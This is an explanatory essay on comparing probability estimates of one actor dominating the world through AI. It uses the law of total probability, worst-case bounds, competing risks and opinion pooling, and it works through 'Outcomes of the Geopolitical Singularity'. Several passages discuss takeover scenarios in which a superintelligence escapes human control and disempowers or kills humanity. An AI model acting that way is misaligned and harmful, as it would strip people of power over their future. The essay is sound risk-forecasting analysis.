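# Comparing estimates that one actor will dominate through AI when each assumes something different

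## What an estimate of AI dominance says and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence may shift power among states and companies, and some researchers expect AI systems to gain power of their own. This could lead to a unipolar outcome, in which a single actor can override all the others and keep them from catching up. That actor could be a state, a company, an AI system or a group whose members act as one. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can override the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the prospect of global dominance for the first country to build very advanced AI could push the United States and China into a dangerous race.

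Estimates of the chance of dominance differ widely. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, the forecast was 6% for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) and 33% for *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates the chance of a unipolar outcome at about 17%. Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, gave a 64% chance to the proposition *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*.

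A reader cannot tell from the percentages alone whether these people disagree, because each group answered a different question. One forecaster with consistent beliefs could give all four answers. To find the real disagreements, the reader has to know what each number is the probability of and what each group assumed when giving it.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as people. Writers set different thresholds for it. For Rendall and colleagues, AGI must perform at least as well as the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people do.

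A forecasting site needs a checkable test for AGI, and the forecast date depends on which test it chooses. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030. "Five years after AGI" is therefore 2032 under the first test and 2035 under the second.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

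Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how fast that transition happens. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems will take over AI research and build better systems, which will then do the research even better. Researchers call this self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. People who expect one actor to dominate rely heavily on this idea. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning, once AI does the research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so rivals can never close even a small gap. A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to copy, steal or negotiate.

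Sources measure takeoff between different points. Metaculus users estimate 28.1 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure from when an AGI comes into existence to when it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. That may happen well before it becomes superintelligent. In their simplest model, the length of takeoff does not affect the result, because they assume it is the same for every AGI. The outcome depends on whether the leading AGI can complete an attack before the runner-up, which started later, completes its defence. So someone who says dominance depends on "fast takeoff" may mean the speed of progress or the size of the leader's head start.

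### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

Two further terms often stand in for "unipolar outcome", and neither means quite the same thing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open who or what the agency is, so a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. Bostrom also counts a moral code if it is universal and self-enforcing and coordinates behaviour at the level of world society. A singleton may contain a great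 variety of independent agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does.

The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the common definition of the term, a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that the standard depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it finds acceptable, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

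A singleton can arise without anyone holding a decisive advantage. Bostrom thinks support for one could build gradually if countries came to see that they could not solve problems such as arms races without it, or quickly after a catastrophe. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The nearest thing to an attempt by treaty was the Baruch plan of 1946. Ben Walker recounts in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* that the United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed. Even if it had passed, the agency would have controlled little beyond one class of weapon, which falls well short of Bostrom's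 definition of a singleton.

The reverse case is an advantage that produces no singleton, and the American nuclear monopoly may be a precedent. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949. John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell favoured preventive nuclear war, but the United States did not wage one, and its monopoly ended. The example is suggestive at best, because it is debatable whether a small stock of early bombs would have allowed world domination. For AI, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which a nuclear-armed state reaches superintelligence first, holds a decisive advantage, and then uses its AI to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. Patell and Guest study a milder possibility. In their strategy of restraint, the United States would commit itself in advance not to threaten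 other countries' survival, even if it came to possess AI that made this easy. They acknowledge that it would be hard to make anyone believe the promise. A state that wanted to dominate could make the same promise and break it once it held the advantage.

These cases show that an outcome is unipolar when one actor has a lasting ability to override the others. A state with this ability qualifies even if it never uses it, but not if it gives the ability away or lets it lapse. A world authority that could overrule every government also qualifies. A treaty among powers that each keep the means to resist does not, and neither does a shared moral code, since no actor enforces it.

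Writers distinguish unipolar from multipolar worlds in different ways, so the same imagined world can get opposite labels. In another of the essay's stories, the nuclear-armed states agree to build a single superintelligence together and tune it to please all their governments. The essay calls this multipolar because no one nation holds the advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences instead of nations, so by their definition a world shaped by a single superintelligence is unipolar.

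### Where estimates differ

Two estimates may differ in the event they describe, the deadline they set, their stated conditions and their unstated ones.

The event being forecast can differ greatly from what a question's title suggests. The Metaculus question about a "singleton" appears to be about economic output, not a singleton as Bostrom defined it. Jacob Pfau, a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted the rule for settling a Metaculus singleton question, apparently this one. The answer is yes if more than half of world output is attributable to the single most powerful AI system within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI, meaning AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year. The answer could therefore be yes if most of the world's governments and firms rented the same AI model, even though nobody dominated anybody, and no if one state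 overpowered its rivals using many different AI systems.

The deadlines for these estimates differ by centuries. Metaculus plans to settle its question about an AI company's military power on 1 January 2036, while the Manifold market runs to 2300. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form "eventually", without giving a date. Someone who doesn't expect dominance until the twenty-second century would give a very low answer to the Metaculus question but could give a high one to the others.

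Some estimates have explicit conditions. The introduction to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, tells forecasters to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. Under that assumption, their answers describe only futures in which people survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also explicitly ask for the probability of a unipolar outcome given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists.

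Their worked examples also show how much an estimate can depend on its inputs. When the inputs make it likely that the runner-up is months behind and that attacks and defences take only days, their model gives at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an average attack time of 30 and an average defence time of 3, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Both sets of inputs are illustrative, so neither result is a forecast, though either could be mistaken for one if quoted without its inputs.

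Unstated conditions cause more trouble than stated ones, because forecasters may not all notice them. The wording "Will transformative AI result in a singleton" presupposes that transformative AI arrives. A forecaster who doubts this could reasonably answer as if it will arrive, or lower her answer to allow for the chance that it never does. A pooled forecast may mix both kinds of answer, and readers can't separate them using the published percentage. The Manifold market has a similar gap, since its traders are betting on what happens between the creation of the first superintelligence and the second. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* mentions that nobody may ever create superintelligence, but calls this very unlikely and divides the whole 100% among the other outcomes.

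### A common target and two counts

Comparing these estimates requires a common target. A suitable one is the unconditional probability, as of today, of a unipolar outcome before 1 January 2050. This probability assumes nothing about takeoff speed, when AGI arrives or survival, so it includes futures with a slow takeoff, late or no AGI, or a catastrophe, each weighted by its probability.

The year 2050 comes from Metaculus, whose singleton question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January of that year. We chose it partly for convenience, because it lets us use one of the best-known estimates without changing its date. A 2036 deadline would also cut off much of the period in which forecasters expect the decisive events, and hardly anyone can say something useful about 2300.

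Even with a 2050 deadline, a condition such as "AGI arrives" still affects an estimate a good deal. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier, but for anyone who still holds the survey's view, an estimate that assumes such AI by 2050 leaves out scenarios that together have nearly a 50% chance.

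Sources also differ on whether an AI takeover counts as dominance by one actor. If a superintelligence escapes human control, strips every government of power and rules alone, it can override all other actors, so the outcome is unipolar in the plain sense of the word. Rendall and colleagues take this view, writing that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, and that an AI beyond human control could end up at the top of it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* acknowledges that a superintelligence could dominate after destroying or disempowering humanity, but counts every such case as existential catastrophe. Amadori and colleagues find the same division between two groups of experts who largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Those who predict dominance by the first developer assume that the developer can keep superintelligence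 under control, while those who predict extinction or permanent disempowerment assume that control will fail.

A narrow count includes dominance only where nothing has destroyed or disempowered humanity. The dominant actor will often be a state or a company under this count, but Bostrom's friendly machine would also qualify if people kept real power over their own lives. A broad count adds the cases in which a single AI system dominates after disempowering humanity. It still excludes catastrophes after which several AI systems share power, or in which humanity perishes and nobody is left in charge. Moving from the narrow count to the broad one therefore requires knowing the share of catastrophes that end with one AI system dominant, which the essay does not estimate.

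Both counts are needed because a low narrow count can come from an author who thinks dominance is unlikely or from one who thinks it is likely but expects an AI system to dominate. The broad count is higher for the second author. The narrow count covers the futures that matter most to a reader who wants to know whether some government or company will end up ruling everyone else.

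## How to remove a condition from an estimate

An estimate with a condition covers only some possible futures. To make it unconditional, we have to add the futures that the forecaster left out and weight each group by its probability. The rule for this is the law of total probability. Write U for a unipolar outcome before 2050 and C for the condition, for example a fast takeoff. Then

P(U) = P(U | C) × P(C) + P(U | not C) × P(not C)

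A forecaster who says "60%, if takeoff is fast" is reporting P(U | C), the probability that one actor will dominate (U) given that takeoff is fast (C). She usually omits P(C), the chance that takeoff is fast, and P(U | not C), the chance of dominance if it isn't. P(not C) is 1 minus P(C), so she doesn't have to estimate it separately.

The omitted numbers can matter more than the published one. Suppose the forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and thinks dominance has a 10% chance without it. Her unconditional estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20%. If she thinks dominance has a 50% chance without a fast takeoff, it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 52%. In both cases she could truthfully have published the same 60%. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless the text names a source for them.)

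### Bounds when a number is missing

Often nobody has published P(U | not C). The law of total probability still limits the answer, because P(U | not C) must lie between 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of dominance given fast takeoff and a 20% chance of fast takeoff, the total is at least 0.6 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 12% and at most 0.6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 92%. The range is 80 points wide, which equals the probability that takeoff is not fast. If she had thought fast takeoff 95% likely, the range would have run only from 57% to 62%, so removing a likely condition adds little uncertainty. If she gave no value for P(C) either, the 60% alone would be compatible with any total from 0% to 100%.

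Economists use the same reasoning when some people in a survey don't answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies the law of total probability to a population in which researchers can observe only some outcomes. From the data, researchers can learn how the observed outcomes are distributed and what share is missing, but nothing about the missing outcomes. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because some of the added people won't answer either. Similarly, asking a thousand more people how likely dominance is after a fast takeoff would reveal nothing about its chances after a slow one. Without further assumptions, researchers can only conclude that the true value lies somewhere in the range consistent with the data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the limits of that range "worst case bounds".

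Two common shortcuts avoid the wide range by relying on unstated assumptions. The first is to quote the 60% as the overall chance, which assumes that dominance is equally likely with and without a fast takeoff. Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they treat data as "missing at random", and Manski thinks that assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. The second is to multiply 60% by 20% and report 12%, which assumes that dominance cannot happen without a fast takeoff and so gives the lowest estimate in the range.

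A range of 12% to 92% is not much use. The statistician William Cochran, who with two colleagues had proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later played the idea down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. Adding assumptions one at a time is more useful, because it shows how far each narrows the range. If a slow takeoff makes dominance no more likely than a fast one does, P(U | not C) is at most 60% and the total lies between 12% and 60%. If P(U | not C) is between 10% and 30%, the total lies between 20% and 36%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Most people who think speed helps the leader would accept the 60% ceiling, but the range of 20% to 36% needs an argument about what slow takeoffs are like.

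### Removing the assumption that no catastrophe happens

Forecasters often assume that humanity survives. For the narrow count, removing this assumption takes only one extra number. Divide the futures up to 2050 into three groups that cannot overlap:

- N: one actor dominates, and nothing has destroyed or disempowered humanity.
- K: a catastrophe destroys or disempowers humanity.
- M: neither happens, either because several actors keep power or because AI never becomes powerful enough to matter.

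Every future falls into exactly one group, so N + K + M = 1. A forecaster who assumes no catastrophe is estimating N ÷ (1 − K), the share of futures without a catastrophe in which one actor dominates. Multiplying her figure by 1 − K gives N. The result is exact here because the narrow count excludes catastrophes by definition, so futures with a catastrophe add nothing to it. If she gives a 30% chance of dominance assuming no catastrophe, and a 20% chance of catastrophe, then N is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% and M is the remaining 56%.

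A more pessimistic forecaster might also give a 30% chance that one actor will dominate if humanity survives, but put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. Her unconditional estimate, counting only cases where humanity survives, is 30% of 30%, or 9%. The first forecaster's unconditional estimate is almost three times as high, even though both give the same estimate assuming survival.

The broad count is the narrow count plus the probability of a catastrophe that leaves a single AI system dominant. Without an estimate of the share of catastrophes that end this way, the first forecaster's broad count could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, and the pessimist's anywhere from 9% to 79%. If both think that half of catastrophes end this way, their broad counts are 34% and 44%, so the pessimist's broad count is higher even though the pessimist's narrow count is lower.

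The calculation has to use the same catastrophe the forecaster was told to rule out. Some questions exclude only human extinction, so multiplying by the chance of avoiding it leaves in futures where people survive under an AI that has taken all power from them. Those futures belong in the broad count, not the narrow one. The periods also have to match, because a chance of catastrophe "this century" is too large to use with a forecast that ends in 2050. If an author has already divided 100% among outcomes that include catastrophe, there is no condition to remove, and multiplying by the chance of survival would count the catastrophe twice.

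### Removing an arrival date

Other forecasters measure time from the arrival of AGI, or assume that it arrives by a certain year. We can convert such a forecast by multiplying the probability of each possible arrival date by the chance of dominance before 2050 given that date, and adding up the results. The sum should also include any chance of dominance before 2050 without AGI.

The chance of dominance given an arrival date depends on how much time is left. It also depends on the chance of catastrophe, because dominance and catastrophe are competing risks, meaning that whichever comes first rules out the other. The term comes from survival analysis, where a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

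Suppose that in each year after AGI arrives, if neither event has happened yet, there is a 3% chance of dominance and a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance that neither happens is 95% in a single year and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, over twenty years. The other 64% splits three to two between dominance and catastrophe, giving 38% and 26%. The table applies the same yearly chances to several arrival dates and assumes that dominance is impossible without AGI.

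| AGI arrives at the start of | Probability | Years left before 2050 | Chance of dominance before 2050, given this arrival | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 20 | 38% | 11.5% |
| 2035 | 30% | 15 | 32% | 9.7% |
| 2040 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Not before 2050 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 26% |

A quicker method would be to multiply the 38% chance that one actor becomes dominant if AGI arrives in 2030 by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2050. That gives 31%, which is too high because a later arrival leaves less time for anyone to become dominant.

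Catastrophes are also easy to mishandle. Ignoring them and using only the 3% yearly chance of dominance gives 45.6% over twenty years, when the correct figure is 38.5%. Multiplying that 45.6% by the 66.8% chance of avoiding a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe for twenty years gives 30.5%, which is too low because it excludes futures in which someone became dominant before a catastrophe would otherwise have occurred.

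The constant yearly chance may be a poor simplification for dominance. If the leader's best opportunity comes just after it builds AGI, most of the probability falls in the first few years, and a forecast for five years after AGI will be close to the forecast for twenty. With a constant 3% yearly chance, those forecasts are 14% and 38%. The yearly chance could also depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrives early because progress is fast, takeoff may be fast too, and the row for 2030 should then have a higher yearly chance than the row for 2040. If a dominant state later destroys humanity, the calculation still counts that future as dominance because dominance came first.

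### When the condition and the outcome are correlated

The chance that both C and U happen is P(C) times P(U | C). Using the unconditional P(U) instead is correct only if C makes no difference to how likely U is. People are tempted to use P(U) anyway whenever they learn of a new possibility after making an estimate.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gives an example in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He had long put the chance of "doom" from AI at 20%, an estimate he settled on before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He writes that he seemingly ought to lower his 20% "perhaps to 12%", which is 20% multiplied by the 60% chance of no pause, but he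 declines to do so.

The 12% would be right if every pause prevented doom and the risk in futures without a pause were exactly Alexander's original 20%. He rejects both assumptions. He expects a pause to help AI safety efforts only a little and mainly to delay the danger, perhaps by centuries. Delay alone doesn't lower an estimate of doom that has no deadline. He also thinks pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer. If AI takes longer to arrive, or if frightening accidents come early enough to serve as warnings, governments are more likely to agree on a pause and researchers are more likely to make AI safe without one.

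An example shows how much this second reason can matter. Suppose half of all futures are easy, with a 5% chance of doom if nobody pauses, and half are hard, with a 35% chance. The average is 20%. Suppose also that governments agree on a pause in 60% of the easy futures and 20% of the hard ones, which makes 40% overall. Even if a pause always prevented doom, the overall chance of doom would fall only to 15%. Most pauses would happen in easy futures, where the risk was already low, so the futures without a pause would have a 25% chance of doom, higher than the 20% average. If a pause only halved the risk, the overall chance would be 17.5%.

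Alexander thinks his chance of doom is a few points above 20% without a pause, and a few points below 20% allowing for a possible pause. He rounds both to 20%, partly because people get annoyed at numbers like 18%, and he admits that he may be attached to the old figure. If "a few points" means two, his figures are 22% and 18%. With a 40% chance of a pause, we calculate that the chance of doom given a pause is then (0.18 − 0.6 × 0.22) ÷ 0.4, or 12%. If it means three, the chance given a pause is 8%. His numbers are consistent, but they can't be worked out from the 20% and the 40% alone.

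#### Long chains of multiplied stages

The same problem grows when someone multiplies many probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less into ten steps. They gave a 60% chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI systems learn faster than people, 16% that running them costs less than $25 an hour, 60% that robots become cheap and good, and 46% that production of chips and power grows enormously. They gave chances between 70% and 95% to the other five steps, which were that progress isn't derailed by regulation, AI-caused delays, wars, pandemics or economic depressions. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

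Steps like these are clearly correlated. For instance, cheap computation and mass production of chips tend to come together. If the ten figures were unconditional probabilities, the chance of all ten steps could be anywhere from zero to 16%, which is the chance of the least likely step and forty times the published result. We calculated this range using bounds that Manski traces to Fréchet and, before him, to George Boole.

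Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say that each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, in which case multiplying the figures is correct however strongly the steps are correlated. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is much higher than the chance they would give without assuming the earlier successes. The dispute is therefore about whether people can really estimate the chance of each step as if the earlier steps had all succeeded.

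Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that even skilled forecasters find it hard to estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for a total of at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. If Trump passed four stages, Silver had underestimated his appeal, so the figures for the later stages should have been higher. Arbital adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

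One case is weak evidence for a general rule. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* disputes that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is a fallacy, and asks for many more examples before anyone decides whether the method helps or hurts. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of website visitors will buy something, and it seems to work reasonably well for them. Unlike AGI forecasters, though, businesses can measure how many people pass each stage.

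Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because an invasion of Taiwan would cut off most advanced chips. Critics pointed out that an earlier step in the estimate already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders agreed that 30% might be too high for this reason.

The chain also leaves out futures that fall behind and then catch up, so it omits the term P(U | not C) × P(not C). In the 99% of futures that are not on track after the first five steps, an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI or an economic boom might still bring the technology about by 2043. If each of these three surprises has a 5% chance, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%. These chances are only illustrations, but when the main route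 has a probability of 0.4%, even an unlikely alternative can contribute most of the total. Anyone who estimates dominance by multiplying the chances of early AGI, fast takeoff and a successful attack by the leader faces the same two problems.

### Why group medians do not multiply

Forecasting sites usually publish the median answer to each question. If one question asks about C and another about U given C, multiplying the two medians seems natural, but the result may be far from what the group believes. Consider three forecasters:

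| Forecaster | Chance of C | Chance of U given C | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Lena | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The medians multiply to 0.25, two and a half times the median of the products. That figure combines Omar's chance of C with Lena's chance of U given C, so it is not any one forecaster's estimate. If we knew only that both medians were 0.5, the median product for three forecasters could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

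Averages have a similar problem. The three forecasters' average chances are 0.53 for C and 0.40 for U given C, which multiply to 0.21, but the average of the forecasters' individual products is 0.16. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) describes a related theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. Suppose two people's probabilities are averaged with fixed weights. Averaging first and then conditioning on an event gives the same answer as conditioning first and then averaging only if the two people agree on how likely the event is, they agree on how likely the outcome is given the event, or one of them has all the weight.

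In the example, if we condition first and then average, Ruth, Omar and Lena count equally and the chance of U given C is 0.40. If we average first, it is 0.16 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.31. The results differ because averaging first weights each forecaster in proportion to the chance they gave C. Ruth, who gave C a 90% chance, counts four and a half times as much as Lena, who gave it 20%.

This may be sensible. If C happens, Ruth will look like the better judge, and we might then trust her more about what follows. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) therefore requires the two orders to agree only when the experts give the event the same probability, because otherwise the event is evidence about whom to believe. Elkin and Pettigrew also doubt that the orders should always agree. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one almost sure that a horse won yesterday and the other almost sure that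 it lost.

Averaging can also create a correlation that none of the forecasters believes in. Suppose one forecaster gives C an 80% chance and U a 60% chance, another gives each a 20% chance, and both think C and U are independent. The first then puts the chance that both happen at 48% and the second at 4%, which average 26%. But their average chances of C and U are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the group thinks C makes U more likely.

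Geometric pooling, another way to combine opinions, gives the same answer whether the group conditions before or after pooling (Pettigrew 2017, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*). We multiply the forecasters' probabilities for each complete possibility, take the nth root for n forecasters, and rescale the results to sum to one. For Ruth, Omar and Lena, the chance of U given C is about 35% in either order. But the method requires each person's probabilities for every combination of events, and forecasting sites generally publish answers to one question at a time.

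Often different people answer the different questions, so no product can be calculated for any individual. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* addresses this by looking for the set of consistent probabilities closest to the ones the forecasters gave. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, propose combining opinions about "basic" events first and using the results to constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. Both methods produce consistent figures, but neither can recover what the people who answered only about AGI would have said about dominance.

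When individual forecasts are available, it is best to convert each one to an unconditional estimate and then take the median. When only medians are available, multiplying them gives the estimate of a hypothetical forecaster who holds both median views, which is a rougher guide to the group's view.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

P(U | C) is the chance of dominance in futures where C happens. It may differ from the chance of dominance if somebody made C happen, because futures where C happens by itself tend to be unusual in other ways.

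In the example of easy and hard futures, suppose again that a pause halves the danger. The chance of doom is 25% in futures without a pause and about 6% in futures with one, a gap of 19 points. If governments paused in every future instead of in none, the chance would fall only from 20% to 10%. Nearly half of the gap is there because pauses happen mostly in easy futures.

Conditional probabilities alone do not show whether a pause helps. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the widest possible bounds on an effect and notes that they often include zero. Alexander's implied figures are a 40% chance of a pause, with a 12% chance of doom given a pause and 22% without one. By our calculation, pausing in every possible future instead of none could lower the chance of doom by as much as 48 percentage points or raise it by as much as 52. Narrowing this range requires an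 assumption about how the futures with a pause would have gone without it.

Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would end in a good pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one. He explains that he is imagining the decision "magically changing", not a world alarming enough for an American government to really make it. Multiplying his 15% by the chance that the United States seeks a pause would therefore be a mistake. The law of total probability requires the chance of success in worlds where the United States actually seeks one, and in those worlds accidents may have frightened China too.

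"Assuming no catastrophe" can be ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example of competing risks, twenty years after AGI the chance of dominance was 38.5% and the chance of catastrophe 25.7%. Among the futures without a catastrophe, 52% have a dominant actor. If catastrophe had been impossible from the start, the chance of dominance would be 46%, assuming the two risks are independent. The 52% is higher because dominance prevents later catastrophes in this model, which makes it more common among the futures without one. If the risks may not be independent, the 46% could be anything from 38.5%, if none of the futures that ended in catastrophe would otherwise have produced a dominant actor, to 64%, if all of them would have. Manski credits the epidemiologist Peterson with beginning the study of such bounds in 1976.

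Multiplying the 52% by the 74.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe correctly returns the original 38.5%. A forecaster who instead imagined a world without the risk would give 46%, and the same multiplication would produce 34%, which is too low. Forecasting questions rarely specify whether to assume that catastrophe was avoided or that the risk never existed, so even a careful conversion can be off by several percentage points.

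## A forecast that separates dominance from catastrophe

Most forecasts of AI dominance are a single percentage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also publishes the inputs, so readers can see how one person's beliefs can yield very different percentages. The essay cites *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, so it dates from that month or later.

The author expects advanced AI to upset the balance of power between countries. Those with better technology would pull ahead until one could perhaps disable the others' armed forces, including nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. The author thinks this instability cannot last long, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage would probably use it to entrench itself. It would end in one of three ways. In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive advantage and uses it to control the future. In the multipolar outcome,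 no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of the century. In an existential catastrophe, humanity dies out or permanently loses its power.

The author first estimates which kind of world the leading AI project will try to bring about, then how likely each attempt is to avoid catastrophe.

| The leading project attempts | Probability | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Attempted, and no catastrophe | Attempted, and catastrophe (our calculation) |
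|---|---|---|---|---|
| a unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| a multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |
| Total | 1 | | 5/12 (42%) | 7/12 (58%) |

The final forecast is therefore about 17% unipolar, 25% multipolar and 58% catastrophe. By our calculation, bids for dominance account for six sevenths of the probability of catastrophe. The author considers these bids more dangerous because a project in a race cuts corners on safety and because its leaders may misuse what they build. In the essay's catastrophe scenario, a nuclear-armed state rushes to gain a decisive advantage in secret. It devotes too little of its research to alignment (giving an AI system the goals its developers intend), and the superintelligence it builds kills or disempowers everyone.

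### One set of beliefs, three percentages

Someone with these beliefs could truthfully give the chance of dominance as 67%, 17% or 40%. The leading project tries to dominate in 67% of futures. In 17%, the narrow count, one nation ends up dominant with humanity intact. The 40% is the chance of dominance if no catastrophe happens, which is 17% divided by the 42% of futures that avoid one. The 67% and 17% come from the essay, and we calculated the 40%.

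If a question says to assume no catastrophe, this author could answer either 40% or 67%, depending on how they interpret the assumption. If they consider only the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe, they would answer 40%. Bids for dominance make up two thirds of all attempts, but most end in catastrophe, so they make up only two fifths of the attempts that avoid it. If they instead imagine that superintelligence was never dangerous, they would answer 67%, since every attempt in the table would then succeed. Multiplying the 40% by the 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the correct 17%, but multiplying the 67% by it gives 28%.

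These two readings of "no catastrophe" differ by 27 points here, and looking back at futures without a catastrophe gives the lower figure. In the invented example of competing risks, they differed by 6 points and looking back gave the higher figure. The direction changes because dominance protected humanity from later catastrophes in that example, while here the attempt to dominate causes most catastrophes.

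The narrow count is therefore low more because of pessimism about safety than because of doubt that anyone could dominate. Suppose another forecaster fully agrees with the author about what the leading project will attempt, but thinks each kind of attempt is half as likely to end in catastrophe. By our calculation, she would give 42% to a unipolar outcome, 29% to a multipolar one and 29% to catastrophe. Dominance would go from the least likely outcome to the most likely.

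Some forecasters are much more optimistic than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. If 3% were the chance of catastrophe after either kind of attempt, the narrow count would be 65%. That is an upper bound, because the tournament's 3% leaves out futures in which people survive but hold no power.

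Having every leading project aim for a multipolar world would cut the chance of catastrophe from 58% to 25%, as the table also seems to imply, only if the futures with bids for dominance were otherwise like the futures with cooperation. As with pauses, governments may be more likely to cooperate in futures that were already safer, for instance because secret projects are hard to hide. Haste probably does make AI projects more dangerous, so some of the 33-point difference is likely a real effect, but the essay gives no way to tell how much.

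### Whether the forecast takes alignment for granted

A commenter on *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* objected that it makes the very strong assumption that AGI will give some country a widely recognised decisive advantage before AGI itself threatens human survival. For that to happen, the countries that are behind would have to accept defeat without a nuclear war, or lose too quickly for nuclear escalation. Alternatively, the leading country would need to align its superintelligence well enough for people to survive while power shifted. The commenter thought the essay neither explained nor defended these claims.

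The author replied that the essay does not say a human faction is likely to gain a decisive advantage first. The author's most likely scenario, at 58%, is that AI takes over while nations compete or fail to coordinate. A project could gain a decisive advantage if it had both a large secret lead and a solution to alignment, which the author called "an unlikely intersection". The author sympathized with the complaint that the opening paragraphs do not make this clear. The commenter accepted the explanation but said the essay had read as though national dominance were the default future.

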